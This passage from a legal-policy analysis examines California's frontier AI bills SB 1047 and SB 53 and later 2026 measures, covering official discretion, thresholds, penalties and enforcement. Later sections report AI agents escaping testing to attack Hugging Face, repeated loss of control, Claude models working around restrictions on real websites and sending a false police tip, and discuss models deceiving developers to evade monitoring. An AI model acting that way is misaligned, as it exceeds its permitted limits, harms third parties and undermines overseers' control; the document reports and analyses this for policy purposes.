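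The Board of Frontier Models, which now had nine members, had to approve any regulation or guidance before it could take effect. The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two members.

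The bill required Board members to be free of outside influence and not to "seek or take instructions from another". But each member served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a governor could dismiss five of the nine at any time. The governor also appoints the secretary who runs the Government Operations Agency. The legislature's four appointees could not block a rule that the governor and the agency wanted unless at least one of the governor's appointees joined them. The Board could not initiate anything, since the agency wrote the drafts, and the Board had no part in lawsuits. Californians elect their attorney general separately, so a governor could ask for a suit against a company but not order one.

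The audits would have given the agency a less obvious way to influence developers. Every year from 2027, the agency would have had to issue binding regulations for auditors, who would have risked fines for recklessly breaking them. Auditors would have had to assess compliance with all of the developer's safety duties, including the duty of reasonable care. If the agency had required auditors to check for a particular kind of test, a developer that did not run it would not have broken the law for that reason alone. But the auditor might have recorded the omission as non-compliance in its report. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of that report, and the attorney general could have used the full version as evidence.

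Anthropic (2024) raised this concern in a letter to Newsom on August 21. As the company best understood it, the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but it found the language ambiguous. The bill required developers to undergo audits but not to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and it limited the agency's regulations to the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the auditing process. A developer could have challenged a rule that created new safety duties as outside that purpose. Rules about how thoroughly an auditor must test a claim would have been harder cases, because a demanding audit standard can change what companies do without formally adding to their duties.

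Critics also objected to auditing against standards that did not yet exist. Kohler and Klaus (2024) reported the complaint that this would lock in the practices of an immature field and attach liability to "nonexistent best practices". In their commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, they replied that independent assessment could help such practices develop. Both arguments are plausible, but the second fits the bill's timetable better. Audits would have started in 2026, a year before the first regulations were due, so the agency could have learned from auditors' findings.

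### Could the agency widen the law?

From 2027, the bill would have let the agency raise or lower the compute thresholds for both newly trained and fine-tuned models. The bill fixed only the dollar floors, which rose with inflation. These were $100 million for a new model and, after the August amendments, $10 million for fine-tuning. Defenders of the final bill wrongly said that officials could narrow its scope but not widen it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the bill line by line for *Guide to SB 1047*, wrote that the agency could raise the compute thresholds but not lower them.

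Mowshowitz was "very confident" that by January 2027 a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and presumed that 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would cost less than $10 million. In that case the dollar floors alone would decide which models were covered, so lowering the compute threshold would change nothing. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100 chip, the first prediction holds only if the chip rents for less than $1.44 an hour, and the second only if it rents for less than $0.48.

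The prediction about new models was reasonable in August 2024. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reported that buyers could then find small blocks of H100 time for $1 to $2 an hour. But *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites a market index that was at $3.06 in September 2024 and fell to $2.36 by June 2025. By October 2026, H100s were renting for $2.74. The table shows how far the agency could have lowered each threshold at different prices before the dollar floor meant further cuts would have had no effect.

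| H100 price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Lowest useful threshold, new models | Lowest useful threshold, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (small blocks, August 2024) | $69 million | No room below 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | No room below 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| $2.74 (October 2026) | $190 million | 5.3 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
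| $3.06 (September 2024) | $213 million | 4.7 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^24 |

For new models, the claim is nearly right. At $2 an hour, the agency could have added models trained with between about 7 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, all of which would have cost more than $100 million, beyond an ordinary startup's budget. The bill also counted every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and an H100 can perform 8-bit operations up to twice as fast as the 16-bit ones assumed here. A developer that got the full benefit could have trained a 10^26-operation model for about $95 million even at $2.74 an hour, in which case the agency could not have added any models below 10^26 operations.

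The claim is weaker for fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, the original threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million, so the agency could have extended the law to companies that spent between $10 million and $42 million fine-tuning someone else's model. A well-funded startup might spend that much. The new $10 million floor still removed the main danger in the July draft, which was that the agency could extend the law to much smaller firms.

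The criteria for setting thresholds also improved. The regulations now had to cover models posing a "significant" risk of critical harm, rather than those posing the "greatest" risk. A court could have found that models near the threshold posed no significant risk if the evidence showed they were harmless.

The agency could also have favoured a company by raising the threshold. With only a handful of models above 10^26 operations, a higher threshold could have exempted one company while leaving its competitor covered. The agency would have had to justify the change under the statutory criteria and get the Board's approval, but the dollar floors would not have prevented this.

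The August amendments also introduced an apparent drafting error that affected the bill's scope. A developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", but the drafters put the $10 million figure into that definition too. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative. Yet cheap fine-tuning is an obvious route to misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for such copies. That was probably the intention, since the framework had to address every kind of later modification. A court would have had to choose between the bill's wording and its evident purpose.

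### What reasonable care adds to existing law

Supporters described reasonable care as nothing new. Kohler and Klaus pointed out that negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. According to Brookings, the earlier wording, "reasonable assurance", had probably demanded more of developers, but courts had hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care. The change therefore likely meant less rigour in safety but more legal certainty.

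Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $5 million and might prevent a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage. If the tests reduce the probability of the attack by two percentage points, they are worth $10 million and the developer should run them. If they reduce it by only 0.2 points, they are worth $1 million and a careful developer could skip them.

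For a barge, we can estimate the probability of an accident from experience. Nobody has comparable statistics for attacks that use frontier models, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* defended the flexible standard for this reason, arguing that AI safety has no bright lines and that the law should therefore judge a developer by what a normal organisation would do in its position. That is a good reason not to write a checklist, but a flexible standard leaves the attorney general free to argue from the more alarming estimate.

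The enrolled text listed four factors for courts to treat as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's framework, whether the developer followed it, how the framework compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with competitors would have protected a company that matched the industry's best practice. But a company could also have looked worse in court because a rival had improved, even if its own conduct had not changed.

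Under existing negligence law, people generally cannot recover damages for a company's carelessness unless it has hurt someone. SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a duty that the state could enforce before any injury, and Kohler and Klaus acknowledged that this would have broadened the state's authority. Anthropic also expected the bill to clarify that foundation model developers may share responsibility when other people foreseeably misuse their models. The familiar standard of reasonable care made the content of the duty more predictable, but the bill would still have given officials new power.

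Some commentators thought the standard too lenient. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. Courts' views of adequate safety would then matter much less, because courts would no longer have to decide whether the developer had been careful. They would still have to decide whether the model had caused the harm, and a developer would owe nothing until a disaster occurred.

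Reasonable care was a difficult standard to apply to open-weight models. The bill did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, but a court could have found it unreasonable to release a dangerous model's weights if anyone could easily remove the safeguards. Brookings observed that this added to developers' burden only to the extent that existing negligence law did not already lead to the same result.

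### Fines after harm, injunctions before it

Under the July draft, a court could have fined a developer for a violation that hurt nobody. The August text allowed fines only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum fine remained 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with 10^26 operations at $2 a chip-hour, that is about $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and punitive damages, with no stated cap.

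Supporters described the new condition as stricter than it was. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred, and Mowshowitz also tied the fines to critical harm. But the bill set no minimum for the injury or loss, so a violation that injured one person would have been enough for a fine, even though the bill's duties concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters.

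Brookings also overlooked the power to seek an injunction. The bill let the attorney general sue over any violation and ask for "injunctive or declaratory relief", even without harm or imminent risk. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) correctly said that the attorney general could seek injunctions, as well as civil penalties in limited circumstances.

The August amendments arguably increased officials' power to have a model shut down. The July draft had allowed a court to order a shutdown or deletion only after harm or when there was an imminent risk. Legislators removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion, along with that condition. Courts could still grant injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so an order to withdraw a model remained possible in principle, but the statute no longer set its own test for one.

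Calvin answered that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary". This overstates the bar for the government. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government seeks a preliminary injunction under an ordinance that expressly authorises one, and shows that it will probably win, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the actual harms on both sides. A company facing the loss of its main product could probably show such harm, but one ordered to rewrite its framework or run further tests might not be able to.

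Anthropic told Newsom that the injunction clause was much narrower than the earlier powers to act before harm, but "still a vector for overreach". An attorney general could, for example, allege just before a release that the testing was inadequate. The company might then agree to extra conditions to avoid months of litigation, without a court ever deciding whether the law required them.

Without injunctions, though, the state could have done little to enforce the bill's main duties before a disaster. A developer that refused to publish any framework could not have been fined for that alone, unless the refusal posed an imminent risk. Mowshowitz accepted the loss of early fines as a compromise and valued the bill chiefly for its transparency, because companies would have to publish their plans and assessments, outsiders could criticise them, and the attorney general could go to court if a plan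 was unreasonable. He called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get", and warned that legislators would write a harsher law after a catastrophe.

The narrower clause Anthropic proposed in July could have kept most of this benefit. It would have let the state compel publication without inviting disputes over the quality of every plan. But the state could not have acted against a plainly inadequate plan until danger was imminent, which supporters of early intervention would consider too late.

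Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The bill would require companies to adopt frameworks and be honest about them, encourage them to make those frameworks effective, and push them to invest in the science of reducing risk. Anthropic's support rested partly on trust in how officials would use their discretion. It expected the remaining burdens to be manageable if the executive branch took "a judicious approach to implementation", and it urged officials not to use the law for unrelated goals.

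### The governor's reasons

Other opponents said less about the breadth of officials' powers. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener that federal agencies should handle risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because they had the technical expertise and resources, and that federal policies would foster innovation better than a patchwork of state laws. It objected to the attorney general and the Board because they were state bodies. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto because it considered the requirements premature, duplicative of federal work and harmful to open-source AI.

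Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His main objection was that it selected models by cost and compute rather than by actual risk. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation that was based on empirical evidence and could keep pace with the technology.

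Newsom did not cite the discretion the bill gave officials as a reason for his veto. In his veto message, he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, to describe what the bill would create, and did not discuss the injunction clause, the audit regulations or the meaning of reasonable care. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

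Newsom's argument about small models has some force, and OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same month, illustrates it. But the bill missed such models partly because legislators had limited officials' discretion. The fixed $100 million floor reassured startups that no agency could bring them under the law, but it also prevented an agency from adding a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. In calling for adaptability, Newsom also overlooked the bill's annual updates to the compute thresholds, although those updates could not have extended the law to models below the floor.

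A law that followed Newsom's criteria would have needed someone to decide which uses were high-risk and which small models were dangerous. Legislators could have written some of those decisions into the statute, but updating them would have required either frequent amendments or an agency with broader powers than the one in SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted leading experts to advise the state. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025.

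## California's SB 53: publish a safety plan and follow it

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and later reworked it to follow the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of the framework's content.

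### From the California Report to the bill

Bommasani and colleagues based the report's advice on the motto "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the state trusts frontier companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the technical knowledge. The companies disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the 50 top AI companies in the state, so a California law can reach much of the industry even if Congress does nothing.

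KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) listed the recommendations in the experts' March draft: companies should disclose risks and vulnerabilities, an independent third party should evaluate models, the law should protect whistleblowers, and legislators should consider a system for informing the government about harmful models. SB 53 made disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting compulsory. For independent evaluation, it only requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators deleted that clause.

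Dropping the audits was one of many concessions to the bill's opponents. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, lists the others. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed some categories of safety incident to events that actually cause harm.

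Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

### Which developers and which harms

Under SB 53, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The definition does not settle Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about failed runs and artificial training data.

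A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. A startup that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 is therefore not a frontier developer, on the natural reading of the text, because its own contribution is a hundredth of the threshold. SB 1047 needed a separate compute threshold and a $10 million floor for firms that fine-tune other developers' models. SB 53 also has no cost test, so the rental price of chips does not affect whom it covers.

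Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. The $500 million revenue test counts affiliates' revenue from the previous calendar year, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue has only the lighter duties, however capable its models are.

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

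- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. SB 53 drops SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms, so a new kind of mass-casualty event would fall outside the law unless it fitted one of the three descriptions. SB 53 keeps the instruction to construe the act liberally, but this gives courts less latitude when the list has no open-ended item.

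### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's own approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The committee's analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

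Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it publicly releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, this is a short notice covering details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Using a model inside the company does not trigger a report, but a large developer must send confidential summaries of its risk assessments for internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

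All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
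- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation meant to elicit such deception does not count.

The whistleblower protections cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee who made the report monthly and share the disclosures with its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that the disclosure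 contributed to their dismissal, for instance, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties to publish and report, but the act sets no fine for breaching those duties.

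### The powers legislators withheld

| Question | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Who can change what is covered? | Only the legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| Who can add to the duties? | Only the legislature, though the Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident-reporting standards as an alternative |
| How open are the definitions of harm? | A minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and three listed kinds of conduct, with no catch-all |
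| When can officials go to court, and for what? | The attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, without waiting for harm; the act gives officials no injunction |
| What procedure and review bind them? | A court decides on penalties; the statute lists criteria for the Department's recommendations and for accepting federal standards |

An earlier draft let the attorney general update the definition of "large developer" by rulemaking, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators gave the task to the Department of Technology instead and limited it to making recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics,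 industry and the open-source community, and prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer determine before training whether the law will apply.

SB 53 does not let any agency write guidance that developers must follow or even consider. It does not require models to be licensed, and it gives no official the power to order a shutdown. A developer that redacts its published framework must keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general an express right to demand that version, but SB 53 does not. The act also bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk.

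Much of the objection to SB 1047 therefore does not apply to SB 53. A hostile governor could not use SB 53 to bring a new company under the law, tighten its safety tests or withdraw its product. But Arnold and Bernardo's case for regular updating also applies to SB 53, because correcting the 10^26 threshold requires a new statute each time, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

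### Judgements that officials still make

The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to address catastrophic risk and have reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The office must use some judgement in deciding whether a document qualifies, since a federal rule might have a shorter deadline but a narrower list of incidents. Each developer, not the office, decides whether to follow the federal standard instead of the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it violates California law, even if the standard is guidance that would otherwise be unenforceable.

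The act also gives federal officials some influence. The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a defence agency bought a classified model under a contract that forbade the developer to publish anything about it, SB 53's publication requirements would not apply to that model.

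The clause that gives the attorney general the most discretion bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Suppose a company announces that its new model "cannot meaningfully assist" a bioweapon attack, and an outside laboratory then gets useful instructions from it. The attorney general would have to decide whether the statement was false, optimistic, or true of the tests the company ran. The developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

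The statute provides no such defence for a developer that departs from its own framework. A company that misunderstood a commitment it wrote could therefore face a penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so the company's good faith might reduce it.

The attorney general must also judge whether a framework is a "compliant document". A framework that omits one of the ten topics clearly does not comply. It is less clear whether a framework complies if it covers a topic in a single vague sentence, and a demanding attorney general could sue over it. The attorney general would have to argue that the developer had failed to describe its approach, because the statute provides no basis for arguing that the approach itself was too weak.

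The statute does not explain how to count violations. If a developer released three models without the required risk summaries and failed to report one incident, the simplest count is four violations, with a maximum penalty of $4 million. Counting each summary missing for a model separately, or each day of delay, would give a much larger figure. A judge would decide, but a company negotiating a settlement would have to consider the higher count. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so nobody else can pursue them if the office declines to sue.

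### Enforcement through SB 53 and around it

Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

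OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required special protections against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods. Bonta's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

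The dispute shows one difficulty in letting companies write the rules they must obey, which is deciding how to read an ambiguous rule. In contract cases, courts often resolve ambiguity against whoever drafted the document, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But courts tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI's. A developer can avoid such disputes by promising less, because a framework with few specific commitments is harder to violate.

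A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the relevant kinds of conduct, but harm counts as resulting from a catastrophic risk only if the risk was on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

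Bonta acted in other ways. His office opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 it sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The office's announcement of the suit accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

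The complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is California's unfair competition law, which prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The other allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, which the state's Civil Code has defined since 1872 to include anything injurious to health. Both laws are far vaguer than SB 53 and allow injunctions, which SB 53 does not provide for.

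A plaintiff could still use SB 53 in such a suit, because the unfair competition law lets plaintiffs treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. OpenAI could answer that it did everything SB 53 required, but the act preserves duties and remedies under other laws, and *Cel-Tech* held that a statute does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it.

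The suit gives critics less reason to be reassured by SB 53's narrow text. Legislators did not give officials the power to demand better testing before a catastrophe, but the attorney general is now seeking a court order against unsafe testing under laws that don't mention AI. OpenAI has some protection because a judge must decide whether to grant the order, but those laws don't define a covered model or set a minimum amount of damage. A more specific safety law might have given officials clearer authority over such incidents and companies clearer notice of what the state expected.

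### Would Anthropic's October incidents have to be reported?

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam.

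SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report any of this. The reporting duty covers only frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. If this Haiku model fell below that threshold, the law only encouraged a report.

Nobody had stolen or altered model weights. No catastrophic risk had materialised, since a false tip caught by a spam filter falls far short of a catastrophe. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so one could argue that Anthropic had lost control of a model that evaded a restriction. But a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury.

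The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require physical harm. Working around a restriction is not necessarily deceptive, since a model may find an unblocked route to a website openly, in steps the developer can read in its logs. The false tip was deceptive, but it misled the police, and the statute covers deception "against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. Many of the actions took place during evaluations, but that alone would not exempt them, because the statute exempts only evaluations designed to elicit that kind of deception.

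Even if a model had lied to Anthropic to get past a control, Anthropic would have had to report it only if the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One false tip does not demonstrate this, but a repeated pattern might, if a capable model evaded safeguards in the same way across many tasks and could use that method in a serious cyberattack. Anthropic would have been the first to judge this, and if it decided not to report, the Office of Emergency Services would have had little information with which to check that judgement.

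The answer could have been the opposite if the police had acted on the tip and an officer had injured an innocent person during an arrest. Anthropic would then have faced a serious argument that a loss of control had caused bodily injury. If that argument succeeded, Anthropic would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but SB 53 would not have penalised slow detection as such, because the deadline runs only from the developer's discovery of the incident.

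Other parts of the law might have brought the events to the state's attention. If Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use had discussed them, the confidential summary of that assessment might have mentioned them. The Philadelphia police could also have filed a report. Members of the public can use the same reporting system, but the office does not have to review their reports.

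### The criticism that officials have too little power

Some critics therefore say SB 53 is too weak, the opposite of the complaint about SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after industry lobbying and traded away provisions on safety and liability. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low bar because a company need only choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. Pho reported that after the Hugging Face attack, Wiener said replacing SB 1047 with a narrower law had been a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that even OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law.

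The penalties support this criticism. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large, and a smaller share for every other large company. In the earlier example, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of about $14 million for a first violation. Suppose a developer skips a month of promised testing that would have cost $5 million. If a court treats this as one violation, the developer saves $4 million even if it is certain to be fined $1 million. Bad publicity, or a suit under another law, may deter it more than the fine.

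SB 53's defenders can reply that the law is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so honest disclosure matters more than heavy penalties. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. This is a good defence of letting companies write their own frameworks, which outsiders can then compare, but it does not justify the law's narrow definition of an incident. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and reveal many of the same faults. SB 53's definition excludes most near misses, so the state may learn little about the events that could be most informative.

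### Auditors in 2026, and a governor's second thoughts

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment. SB 813, by Senator McNerney, sets up a system for the state to designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. That work has instead gone to the Government Operations Agency, which would also have administered much of SB 1047.

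On September 18 Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which set deadlines for the agency. By May 1, 2027, it must publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations, and by December 1, 2027, it must complete the groundwork for the auditor registry and begin running it. The order also told the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16, 2026, and to consider at least four:

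- requiring large frontier developers to have verification organisations on site for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would keep testing;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents like those that large developers had recently reported.

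The September laws apparently do not make verification compulsory for frontier developers; if they did, the first two proposals would be unnecessary. For now, the Government Operations Agency's choice of criteria mainly affects the auditors. If a later statute required every large developer to hire a state-designated verifier, the same criteria would help determine which safety tests developers had to pass. The agency would then have a power much like the one the Frontier Model Division would have had over accredited auditors.

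Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. On November 18, the governor published the agency's recommendations, which went further than the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

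Two months earlier, the order had suggested letting a verification organisation decide which standards were adequate. The recommendations give that role to the state. They also extend beyond the few companies that SB 53 covers, to firms that may never have trained a frontier model. These changes would answer the complaint that officials have too little power, but would revive the older objection that they have too much. That objection would be more justified than it was against SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have needed a judge to stop a model.

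The wording of a bill will determine how much discretion the new powers give officials. A shutdown clause could define an emergency by the number of people in danger, require written reasons and give the developer a hearing within days, or it could leave all of this to the official in charge. The cap on self-improvement is harder to draft. If it applied only where a model worked "without human input", a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step. A broader definition might cover a laboratory's ordinary use of AI to write its code.

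The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies regulatory design, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Their recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

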